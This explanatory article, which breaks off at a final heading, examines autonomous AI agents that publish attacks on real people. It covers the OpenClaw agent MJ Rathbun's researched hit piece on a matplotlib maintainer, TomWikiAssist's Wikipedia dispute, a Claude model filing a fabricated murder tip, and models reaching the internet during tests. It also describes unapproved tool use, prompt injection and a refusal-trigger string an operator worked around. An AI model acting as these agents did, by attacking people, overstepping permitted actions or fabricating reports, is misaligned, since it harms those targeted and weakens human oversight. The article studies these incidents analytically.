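# Autonomous AI agents that publish attacks on real people

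## Agents that can publish, and the people around them

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh described the episode the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The person who set up the agent later came forward anonymously and denied having read the post before it went online. Shambaugh reprinted that statement in a follow-up on The Shamblog.

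### Answers and actions

A chatbot sends its answer to the person who asked, and the answer usually goes no further unless that person shares it. An agent uses the same kind of language model, but the software around the model runs some of its output as commands. If the model writes a command to post a comment, the comment appears on somebody's web page.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous agent as a system that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, calls outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. By this definition, a plain chatbot has neither tools nor lasting memory, but many chatbots have since gained web search and some memory, so the distinction is less clear than it was. The ability to act without approval matters most for judging what an agent publishes. An agent's operator, who may not be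 watching when it acts, is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and keeps it running.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The matplotlib agent ran on OpenClaw, a free agent framework, which is to say the software that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and a schedule. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project under the name Clawdbot. It let a user control a computer by sending it WhatsApp messages. The name played on Claude, the model from the company Anthropic that the project first used, and after Anthropic raised trademark concerns the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two or three days later. (Li and colleagues give 29 January for the last change; Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, give 30 January.)

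OpenClaw grew very fast. By 3 March, about 250,000 users had given it a star on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, more than any other software project there had received. The attack on Shambaugh came on 11 February, less than two weeks after the final renaming, so many operators at the time must have been new to the software. OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February, and the project has since moved to a foundation.

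Public interest in OpenClaw has fallen a long way from its March peak, as Franzen (2026) observed at the end of August in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, but development has not slowed. The foundation released version 2.0, which adds shared workspaces for teams, on 30 August. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted 933 contributors and over 16,000 code changes in the release, roughly half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Companies have also started to fund the project. Watt (2026) announced the software firm Red Hat's support in September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. Releases continued into the autumn with OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

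Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network where agents post and comment and humans may only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, though security researchers traced these to about 17,000 human owners. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) later analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

### One cycle of an agent

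OpenClaw runs as a single long-running program on a machine that the operator controls. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, although an operator can also run one locally. The program assembles text, sends it to the model, carries out any commands the model returns, and sends the results back to the model.

A timer starts the cycle. OpenClaw's documentation calls it the heartbeat and says it runs every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each time, the framework sends the model a standing instruction to read and follow a checklist in the file HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the framework discards, so an idle agent produces no messages. Operators can also schedule specific tasks, called cron jobs. The matplotlib agent relied on these. Its operator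 told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself.

Next come the files. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so an agent's continuity has to come from text on disk. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, describes the main ones:

- SOUL.md, the character file, tells the agent who it is and how to behave.
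- AGENTS.md holds operating rules, such as when to speak in a group chat.
- MEMORY.md holds notes for the long term.
- A folder of dated logs records what happened in each session.

OpenClaw's documentation lists the character file among the files the framework inserts into the prompt. Bau Lab's description is less consistent, and in one place it has the model open the file itself as its first action, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. Either way, the character file is part of the model's input before the day's work begins.

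Suppose the scheduled job is to check for mentions. The model writes a command for gh, a program that operates a GitHub account from the command line, to fetch recent comments addressed to the agent. The framework runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. A maintainer's comment rejecting some code is therefore in the same input as the character file and the operator's instructions. Li and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's architecture has no formal boundary between instructions and data. Security researchers worry about this because a stranger can hide commands in a web page or an email (prompt injection). An ordinary rejection can also affect what the agent does, because the model continues from it in whatever way its training and its files make likely.

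The model then writes out a next step, which could be a polite reply, corrected code, a web search about the person who commented, a blog post, or nothing. Apart from any restraint its developer trained into the model, nothing in the basic loop checks whether the step is fair to the people it affects.

To carry out the step, the framework calls a tool. The tools include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), file operations and web requests, and they run with the full privileges of the user account that started OpenClaw. OpenClaw can show certain commands to the operator and wait for approval, but it also has an "allow always" setting. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment which found that most users choose this setting for convenience. Version 2.0 strengthened the approval controls, along with sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off part of the machine)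 and auditing. These changes help operators who want to be asked, but the operator of the matplotlib agent apparently did not want to be. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The result of the tool call goes back to the model, and the loop runs again. OpenClaw's default settings don't limit the number of rounds, so the loop continues until the task is finished or someone steps in. As it works, the model writes notes to the daily log and sometimes to the long-term memory. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes an agent whose user told it that it was going in circles on a bug and should write down what it had tried. The agent saved that advice as a memory and mostly followed it from then on. A note about a quarrel would carry over in the same way. The agent can also rewrite its checklist and its character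 file, since both are ordinary text files in its working directory.

### A publishing account with no editor

The agent in the matplotlib case used ordinary tools, none of them built for attacking people. It had a GitHub account and the gh program, which it needed to contribute code. It also had a website hosted on GitHub's github.io domain and made with Quarto, free software that turns plain text files into web pages. To publish an article, an agent writes a text file, converts it with Quarto, and uploads the result with much the same commands it uses for code. It can then post a link to the article under the maintainer's comment with one more command.

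The operator said they had told the agent to blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. Progress reports that would otherwise have been private became public, and the operator could read them no earlier than everyone else. An editor reads a newspaper article before it appears, and even a personal blog post has been read by its human author. If the operator's statement is true, no human read the post about Shambaugh until it was public.

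The operator took one precaution by running the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The sandbox did not protect third parties, because the agent could still reach GitHub and publish there.

OpenClaw also doesn't report each heartbeat to the operator by default. A heartbeat is a full turn of the agent, but according to the documentation, its closing message goes to nobody unless the operator changes the setting. Bau Lab had smaller cases of agents sending text that nobody had read first. An agent named Mira began by sending unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop, according to the introduction on the lab's page.

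### Pull requests and maintainers

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to use and change. Outsiders cannot change the official copy directly, so they edit their own copy and submit a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt their changes. A maintainer reviews the proposal, may ask for revisions, and either merges it into the official code or closes it. Maintainers routinely close pull requests. On GitHub, the discussion is normally public and shows which maintainer's account made the decision.

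Maintainers are often unpaid, and a mistake in their code can spread widely. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh reported that coding agents had brought a surge of low-quality contributions, which the maintainers could not easily keep up with reviewing. Matplotlib responded by requiring a human in the loop for any new code, someone who can show that they understand the change. It did so partly because an agent can produce a pull request in minutes and at little cost, while a careful review still takes a person's time.

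Other projects have similar rules and give further reasons. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* always treats the human contributor as the author, who is fully accountable for the code and expected to answer questions about it during review. If an agent works alone, the reviewer has nobody to ask. NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents to submit pull requests autonomously and asks people not to let AI speak for them in discussions, except for translation or grammar. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills, also considers agents a significant security risk.

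The scientific library silx, in its *Policy on generative AI*, bars AI from all issues marked as easy, on the ground that their value lies in a human learning by doing them. Projects need new maintainers, and small tasks are one way to train them. Even if an agent fixed such an issue perfectly, a newcomer would lose the chance to learn from it. The theme of the post about Shambaugh was that code should be judged on its merits, but in silx's view good code is only part of what a contribution is for.

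Not every developer wants a rule this strict. In late February 2026, contributors to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, voted on adopting matplotlib's policy word for word. Jehudi wrote on the project's mailing list that automated submission was a natural next step, and proposed a softer clause that would let the project ban people whose bots send low-value work but still allow good uses. Matplotlib's maintainers expect to revise their own rule as AI becomes more reliable.

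### The five parties

Five parties recur in any case of this kind.

| Party | Role | In the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sets up the agent, gives it accounts, keeps it running | An anonymous individual |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Several; the operator switched between models |
| Framework author | Writes the software that joins the model to tools, memory and a schedule | Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw's other contributors |
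| Host | Stores the agent's text and serves it to readers | GitHub |
| Target | Is the person the text is about | Scott Shambaugh |

The operator knows the most about a particular agent and can stop it most directly. Almost anyone can become an operator. The Hugging Face author spent over $400 on Claude in one week of heavy use, but thought that a $10 monthly subscription to a cheaper model would allow a lot of use.

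A model developer sees the requests that reach its own servers, and could in principle refuse some of them or close an account, but it sees nothing when the model runs on the operator's own machine. In the matplotlib case, the operator switched between providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The developers of the OpenClaw framework see even less, because it stores its data locally, with no central server between user and agent. By the time of the attack, people had already installed it on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Shambaugh concluded that no central actor could shut such agents down.

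The host can remove a page or suspend an account without knowing who runs the agent. But removal takes away evidence, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the agent's account in place as a public record.

The target has no agreement with the operator and may be unable to find out who the operator is. Shambaugh couldn't ask for the agent to be switched off until the operator chose to make contact, and by then the agent had kept running for six days after publishing the post.

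## What happened in the recorded cases

### The issue and the pull request

The matplotlib case started with a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had found himself. In a few places, matplotlib joined columns of numbers with column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy. This function is slow because it interleaves the numbers in memory as it copies them. A faster method is to use vstack, which copies each column as one block, and then a transpose, which swaps rows and columns without moving any data. The result is the same if the inputs have matching dimensions.

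Shambaugh wrote up the change as issue 31130, with benchmarks and an outline of the solution, under the label "Good first issue", which marks an easy task for newcomers. He could have made the change himself in less time than it took to describe it. He explained on The Shamblog that such issues let beginners learn with little at stake, and with help from maintainers, while still making a contribution they can be proud of.

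The agent MJ Rathbun, using a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, submitted pull request 31132 to address the issue. It described its work in a blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It had written a script to check where the replacement was safe, found three such places and changed three files. It reported that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36% less time.

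Shambaugh closed the request. The agent quoted the closing comment as saying the issue was "intended for human contributors", and complained that there had been no technical review. His reasons were that matplotlib requires a human in the loop and that the label marks issues prepared as training exercises, an effort that is wasted on an agent. Shambaugh also wrote on the pull request that speed was one goal alongside trust, a manageable reviewing burden and a healthy community.

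The maintainers later discussed the change itself and decided against it because the gain depended too much on the machine and they thought the change was too fragile to be worth the effort. Shambaugh concluded that matplotlib wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

A reader commenting on The Shamblog thought this contradicted the first explanation. The reader argued that a human newcomer would have wasted time on the same issue, and that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another reader replied that a human would at least have got feedback to learn from. The issue did turn out to be a poor choice for a beginner, but the maintainers only found that out after the closure, so Shambaugh could not have given it as the reason at the time.

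### Three posts with one date

After the closure, the agent used the gh program to fetch Shambaugh's GitHub profile and search for his issues and pull requests in matplotlib. It later published these commands under the comment "Research the target". It counted at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had merged. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him.

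The resulting post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. It started from the fact that Shambaugh had closed the request because an agent had submitted it, without finding fault with the code. The agent then accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had merged his 25% speedup but rejected the agent's 36% speedup.

The harsher passages, which Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, were about his motives. The agent wrote that its work had threatened him and made him question his own value if a machine could do the job. It claimed that he had "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom" out of "insecurity, plain and simple". A list of merged pull requests is not evidence for any of this. The agent also alleged that he had hidden comments from other bots on the issue, and it called the closure prejudice. Shambaugh said that the agent ignored the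 context and presented invented details as fact.

The agent uploaded the post to its website and then commented on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by his username and linking to the article. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, preserved the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent had first linked to the wrong web address, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. By its own account, everything from the pull request to the public quarrel took two hours.

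*Two Hours of War* came next. It reads like a progress report on a working day, with headings for the agent's actions, lessons and obstacles. The operator had asked for something like this in the instructions for the blog, including reflections on improvements and a record of the agent's dealings on GitHub. The post lists the attack in the same format as the code, under the heading "Counterattack", and includes the wrong web address among the obstacles.

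Under what it had learned, Rathbun listed four lessons:

- Some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit.
- "Research is weaponizable", because a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy.
- Blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour.
- One should fight back and not accept discrimination quietly.

The agent also planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights", and consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued. A human contributor who disagreed with a decision would normally have started with such an appeal, but the agent considered it only after publishing an article about the person who made the decision.

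The apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, is dated 11 February, like the other two posts. The website CoClaw quotes its admission, "I crossed a line in my response", and reports that the agent described its earlier reaction as personal and unfair. Shambaugh noted that the original attack stayed online after the apology. A later post on the forum of the security company Sysdig, *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, reported that the attack had been taken down, though copies remained available.

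### The agent's last days on GitHub

None of this interrupted the agent's work. Shambaugh had asked readers for ways to analyse its activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to extract the data. Shambaugh extended it and published the result on The Shamblog. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack went online eight hours into that period. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said the attack had taken up one or two of those hours.

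On 12 February, Willison observed that the agent was still submitting changes to many open-source projects and blogging about them, despite the apology. It was still doing so the following week. By then the press had reported the story, and Ars Technica had printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

Around this time, the agent wrote in a comment on its own website's code that its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens arguing. (Model developers charge by the token, a unit of text.) It said this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident. But it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh warned readers not to put much weight on the comment because it was so confused.

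Shambaugh had meanwhile asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He offered anonymity but asked the owner to prove the claim by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The person who came forward published a statement on the agent's blog, which showed control of the site, but Shambaugh still described the operator as anonymous and unverifiable.

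The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement, when the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its post, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the statement's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The apology came six days after the attack, and Shambaugh thought it half-hearted.

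The agent published one more post, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*, which described its configuration and reproduced most of its character file. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The GitHub account went inactive little more than a week after the attack, the day before Shambaugh wrote about the statement on The Shamblog. He published that post no later than 20 February, when the security writer Bruce Schneier added a link to it in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026).

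### An agent blocked by Wikipedia

A few weeks later, another OpenClaw agent got into a dispute with Wikipedia volunteers. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account. The agent began editing under the username TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. The volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing in one of them and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI built with Claude and OpenClaw. It put a notice on its user page that said the same and added that it took responsibility for checking its own facts and sources.

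Wikipedia already banned editors from generating articles from scratch with a language model, and it requires approval for bots. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude models, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, where other editors leave it messages. Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked there what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length a day later and gave the full name of its alleged operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities. An editor posted the character string again, this time without effect. That editor later found signs in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the software between the two attempts.

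The agent responded with a complaint on the talk page, in a section whose title included "Conduct concerns". It cited three Wikipedia rules. It wrote that the editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and that posting the string was harassment because it interfered with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion. It also called the requests for the operator's identity an attack on a private individual, although the agent had named the operator itself. The block kept it from filing at the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing there. It then lost the right to edit even its talk page.

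On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) on a blog hosted on GitHub, like MJ Rathbun's. It named two editors by username and its operator by first name. The post is much milder than the one about Shambaugh. The agent accepted the block as "fair," writing that it had not applied for approval and had been editing at scale. It objected that editors then asked about its operator and hardly mentioned its edits.

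The agent's post also treats the two editors differently from the way MJ Rathbun treated Shambaugh. It describes what they did on public pages and says almost nothing about their characters. One editor had asked whether the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or whether the agent had decided to. The agent answered that the operator had set a general direction and that it had chosen the articles itself. It thought the editor was looking for a human to hold responsible, and called that "a reasonable thing to want". It was sharper about the other editor, who had posted the string, asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and sent an email to find out whether a human was reading. It called the string "a direct attempt to manipulate my responses". But when the same editor asked whom "I" referred to in the agent's messages, the agent considered the question hostile in its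 framing but "not wrong".

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* described the agent's posts as angry, though the word may fit others better than it fits *The Interrogation*. The agent's talk-page complaint was certainly more aggressive, since it asked the community to act against a particular person. *The Interrogation* doesn't mention the complaint, so someone who read only the blog would see the agent being questioned and wouldn't learn that it had made an accusation itself.

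Although its tone is calm, the blog is unreliable in other ways too. The agent claimed that the string did not affect its responses, but the first attempt had stopped it from responding. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), it wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the week patrollers caught it. Neither error harms anyone in particular.

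Wikipedia adopted its general ban on text written by language models on 20 March, eight days after the agent posted its complaint and two weeks after patrollers first flagged the account. Gizmodo reversed this order, introducing the complaint as a sequel to the ban. The agent's operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, called the block an overreaction. He also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the post may not have been entirely the agent's idea.

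The two agents also went public at different stages. MJ Rathbun published first and listed an appeal to the maintainers as a possible next step. TomWikiAssist made its case on Wikipedia, under Wikipedia's rules, until it could no longer write there. It then moved to its blog and to Moltbook, where another agent offered it sympathetic advice. Both agents had a public outlet that the people who had refused them could not shut down.

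Blocked agents do not always respond with a post. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and made AI-written edits to a range of articles through residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes). The Wikipedian reports that the account shut down when editors confronted it, and they blocked it.

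### The false tip in Philadelphia

MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both wrote about people who had refused them something. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a false report without any such dispute. It was in an automated test in which it had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police list unsolved killings and ask for information.

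*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form on the site, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the content as an invented eyewitness account. The design of the test largely explains this, because the obvious thing to do with a tip form is to submit a tip, and a model that has witnessed nothing can only make one up. The mistake was to do this on a live site, where the form went to real investigators.

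It is unclear whether the tip pointed to a suspect, so it should not be counted as an accusation against a particular person. If it had named someone, the consequences could have been worse than those of a hostile blog post, because police may act on a witness's statement. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

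The police learned where the tip had come from only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent it 81 days earlier. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models. Anderson notes that in a separate incident in the report, a model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not identify, instead of stopping before submission.

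In the Philadelphia case, a routine test produced a false report about a real crime. The company that trained the model was also running it. There was no quarrel and no combative character file, so precautions aimed only at agents that get into arguments would have missed the case.

### How common such cases are

Nobody knows how often agents publish attacks on people. Shambaugh wrote in February that he knew of no earlier case of an AI trying to force its code into a project by attacking a maintainer's reputation. This makes his case the first to become widely known, though earlier ones may have happened.

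In December 2025, a couple of months before the matplotlib case, agents in a project called AI Village wasted prominent open-source developers' time by sending them unsolicited "acts of kindness". This was the nearest precedent Willison mentioned, but he thought MJ Rathbun's conduct was significantly worse because it involved attacking someone's reputation to try to get code accepted.

Each case came to light through unusual circumstances. Shambaugh understood how OpenClaw agents worked, had time to write a long account on the day of the attack, and maintained software that millions of people use. Someone without these advantages might have ignored a similar post or assumed an angry human wrote it. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI as soon as patrollers flagged it. An agent that didn't disclose this might have passed for an ordinary editor with a grievance. The Philadelphia police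 learned of their case from the developer, months later. There are probably more cases than the known ones, though nobody can say how many.

Some reported cases may not have been attacks by autonomous agents. A few Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was a bot, and Shambaugh gave a 5% chance that MJ Rathbun was a human posing as one. A careful count would have to separate confirmed agents from suspected ones, and posts that an operator requested from posts that nobody requested.

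A rate also needs a denominator. The most useful one would be the number of times agents with publishing accounts have had their work refused, but no one records that. User counts are a poor substitute because registrations can be inflated, as Moltbook's were, and because many OpenClaw agents may have no blog and no dealings with strangers. Even MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to many projects, seems to have attacked only one person, since Shambaugh found no other attacks by it.

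Anthropic has done one search in which the total number of records checked is known, though it was for a different kind of behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company checked 481 million records of model activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during security evaluations. The same outside partner built the tests in which all four incidents happened. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. One uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

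Dividing four by 481 million does not give the risk that an agent will attack someone in writing, because the search was for hacking and the incidents depended on a faulty setup that an ordinary operator would not have. The example does show what a developer can do with records of its own models' activity. A search of one developer's records could not have covered all of MJ Rathbun's activity, because that agent used several companies' models.

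Outside the companies, people have hardly begun to collect such cases. Wikipedia editors started a discussion in mid-February about how to protect the site from AI agents, and it had drawn over 140 comments by late March, but it is not a register of incidents. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples. CoClaw judged that the public record of the matplotlib case did not prove "a vast new pattern", but did show a tactic clearly enough to alarm people whose work includes rejecting contributions. That seems about right, since one well-documented attack shows that an agent can do this with ordinary tools but gives almost no information about how many others have.

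## Autonomy and the evidence for it

People who say that one of these agents "acted on its own" may mean any of four things:

- Authorship: no human wrote the text.
- Instruction: no human ordered it.
- Approval: no human read it and agreed to it before it went out.
- Foresight: no human could have expected it.

If nobody could have expected a post, then nobody wrote, ordered or approved it. But people could still have expected a post that nobody wrote, ordered or approved. Proof that a model wrote the text shows little about what the human did, because someone can tell a model to write an insulting article and publish the result without writing any of it. An operator can also order a post and never read it, or approve a post that nobody ordered.

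No human wrote the false murder tip in Philadelphia, and nobody has reported that anyone at Anthropic ordered or approved it. But anyone who considered the test's design could have guessed that this might happen on a page with a tip form.

The Wikipedia edits are similar. TomWikiAssist wrote that its operator, Bryan Jacobs, did not review the edits before they went live and learned about them the same way the editors did. But in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Jacobs said he had sent the agent to Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing and the bot could add it. So he expected edits, though not these particular ones. Whether a human could have expected an action depends on how precisely the action is described. MJ Rathbun's operator, who sent an agent to propose code to strangers, could certainly expect rejections and perhaps arguments. Whether the operator could have expected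 a personal attack is harder to say, and depends largely on the character file.

### The activity log

The best evidence about MJ Rathbun is the 59-hour run of activity on its GitHub account, which Shambaugh analysed on The Shamblog. The run includes the pull request, the attack (eight hours in) and the apology. One person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was in response to other people, and he thought the pattern reflected the habits of American GitHub users more than the bot's.

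The log shows what the account did on GitHub but not what the operator typed to the agent, and the operator could have sent a message at any point in the 59 hours.

A short calculation shows how far the log can take us. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there are three hypotheses: an agent attacked without orders, an agent attacked on orders, or a human was posing as an agent. Give each a prior probability of one third. Suppose also that such a long run of activity is 90% likely if an agent was at work, with or without orders, and 5% likely if a human was posing as one. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of all three products. For the human impostor, the priors cancel and this gives

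0.05 / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.027

The probability of an impostor falls from 33% to about 3%, and each of the two agent hypotheses rises to 0.90 / 1.85, or about 49%. Another 59 hours of the same activity would still leave the two equal. An agent is active during the same hours whether or not it is under orders, so favoring one hypothesis over the other requires some other evidence.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an agent ran the account but a human wrote this one post. The timing doesn't rule that out, but the text of the post makes it unlikely.

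### Style, speed and apostrophes

Shambaugh found very strong signs of AI writing in the agent's posts: em-dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions, lists, headers and a tone that never varied. The operator's later statement has spelling errors, wanders more and sounds like a different writer. It also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggested to Shambaugh that the operator had written it in a word processor and pasted it in.

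The same check on the character file, as reprinted on The Shamblog, shows plain apostrophes everywhere except in one line, which has curly ones. That line begins "Don't stand down" and tells the agent not to let humans or AI bully it. The operator said they didn't know when it had appeared or changed. The curly apostrophes hint that a person pasted the line in, but the evidence is weak because a model can produce them too and characters often change when people copy text.

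The agent's speed, like its style, suggests that it acted autonomously. It researched Shambaugh and produced two posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts contained obvious factual errors of the kind that models make. Rathbun also listed some mechanical obstacles in *Two Hours of War*. The agent could not find the gh program until it used the full path, and it saved the article in two folders because it had confused two ways of laying out a website.

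A model therefore very likely wrote the attack. But the style and the folder mistakes don't show whether the operator asked for it, since a model would produce both either way. *Two Hours of War* mentions no human instruction, which is slight evidence that there was none, but the operator could have told the agent to leave that out, or edited the post.

### What the operator admitted and denied

Only the operator has given a direct account of any instructions or approval they gave the agent, and nobody else can confirm it. They said they gave very little day-to-day guidance. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". They summed up their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

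Short replies don't rule out an order. "Write a blog post exposing this guy" is seven words.

The operator's denial also contains a sentence that, taken literally, is an admission. Between denying that they instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denying that they reviewed the post before it went up, the operator's published statement reads: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not". The clauses on either side are both denials, "or" fits a negative sentence better, and an operator who dictated the agent's replies would be unlikely to offer "respond how you want" as a typical message. The Decoder also reported that the operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it in advance.

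Correcting the slip only clarifies what the operator meant to claim. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have had good reason to deny it in the same words, so the denial is little help in deciding between the two agent hypotheses.

The operator's account is more convincing about approval. The operator admitted telling the agent to answer comments without asking, which is embarrassing, though less so than admitting to a planned attack. That instruction waived approval for the agent's replies in advance. It also suggests that the agent had previously brought comments to the operator and waited for an answer.

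### Shambaugh's odds and the sceptics

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh put odds on three possibilities.

| Possibility | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% |
| A human was posing as an AI | 5% |

These are Shambaugh's own estimates, and he did not calculate them. The 75% covers two versions of the story, which he did not estimate separately. In one, the operator wrote a combative character file and the attack followed predictably from it. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file until it was combative. He thought the truth was probably somewhere in between.

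The activity log can't be used to tell whether anyone ordered the attack, so the ratio of 75 to 20 must have another basis. Someone who began with even odds would reach that ratio only if the remaining evidence were nearly four times as probable without an order as with one. Some of it does point that way. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the site. There was also little reason beforehand to expect the post to go viral.

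The case for an ordered attack is that the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days, had access to the blog and may have made up the character file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. That would have given the operator a reason to stage the attack, although Shambaugh thought opportunistic outsiders were more likely to be behind the coin. An unordered attack still looks more likely than an ordered one, but a factor of nearly four seems a little high, given how much depends on the word of an anonymous person with something to hide.

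In a comment under Shambaugh's post, a reader named Évelyne doubted that the agent had acted on its own. Évelyne argued that the attack departed too sharply from the tone and concerns of the agent's other posts, and that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, loses track of much simpler characters. Évelyne suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took it personally when Matplotlib refused the character because of what it was, and needed only to prompt the agent to get revenge.

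This is a version of the ordered-attack scenario, so the 59 hours of activity are not evidence against it. But the change of tone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rejection for being an AI was new input to the model and would probably have changed its output whether or not a human stepped in. The operator also switched between models, so the limits of Claude Opus may not be relevant.

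A laboratory study gives sceptics better support. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents, including the Bau Lab agents mentioned earlier, misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line. The researchers were surprised that the agents very rarely used their heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue goals by themselves. Instead, the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and most of the apparently autonomous actions involved a human who had noticed a failure or restarted something. An upgrade fixed some of the bugs, but the researchers still saw no such independent behaviour without explicit instructions.

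MJ Rathbun did have explicit instructions to manage its own schedule and stop asking. So the study makes it less believable that an agent would run for days unless a human had set it up to, but it offers little evidence about whether the operator of an agent already set up to run alone ordered a particular post.

Shapira and colleagues also place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at that level can carry out a defined task by itself but doesn't reliably recognise when it should hand over to a human. This is a low degree of autonomy, but it is enough for an agent to publish an article.

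### What timing can reveal about an account

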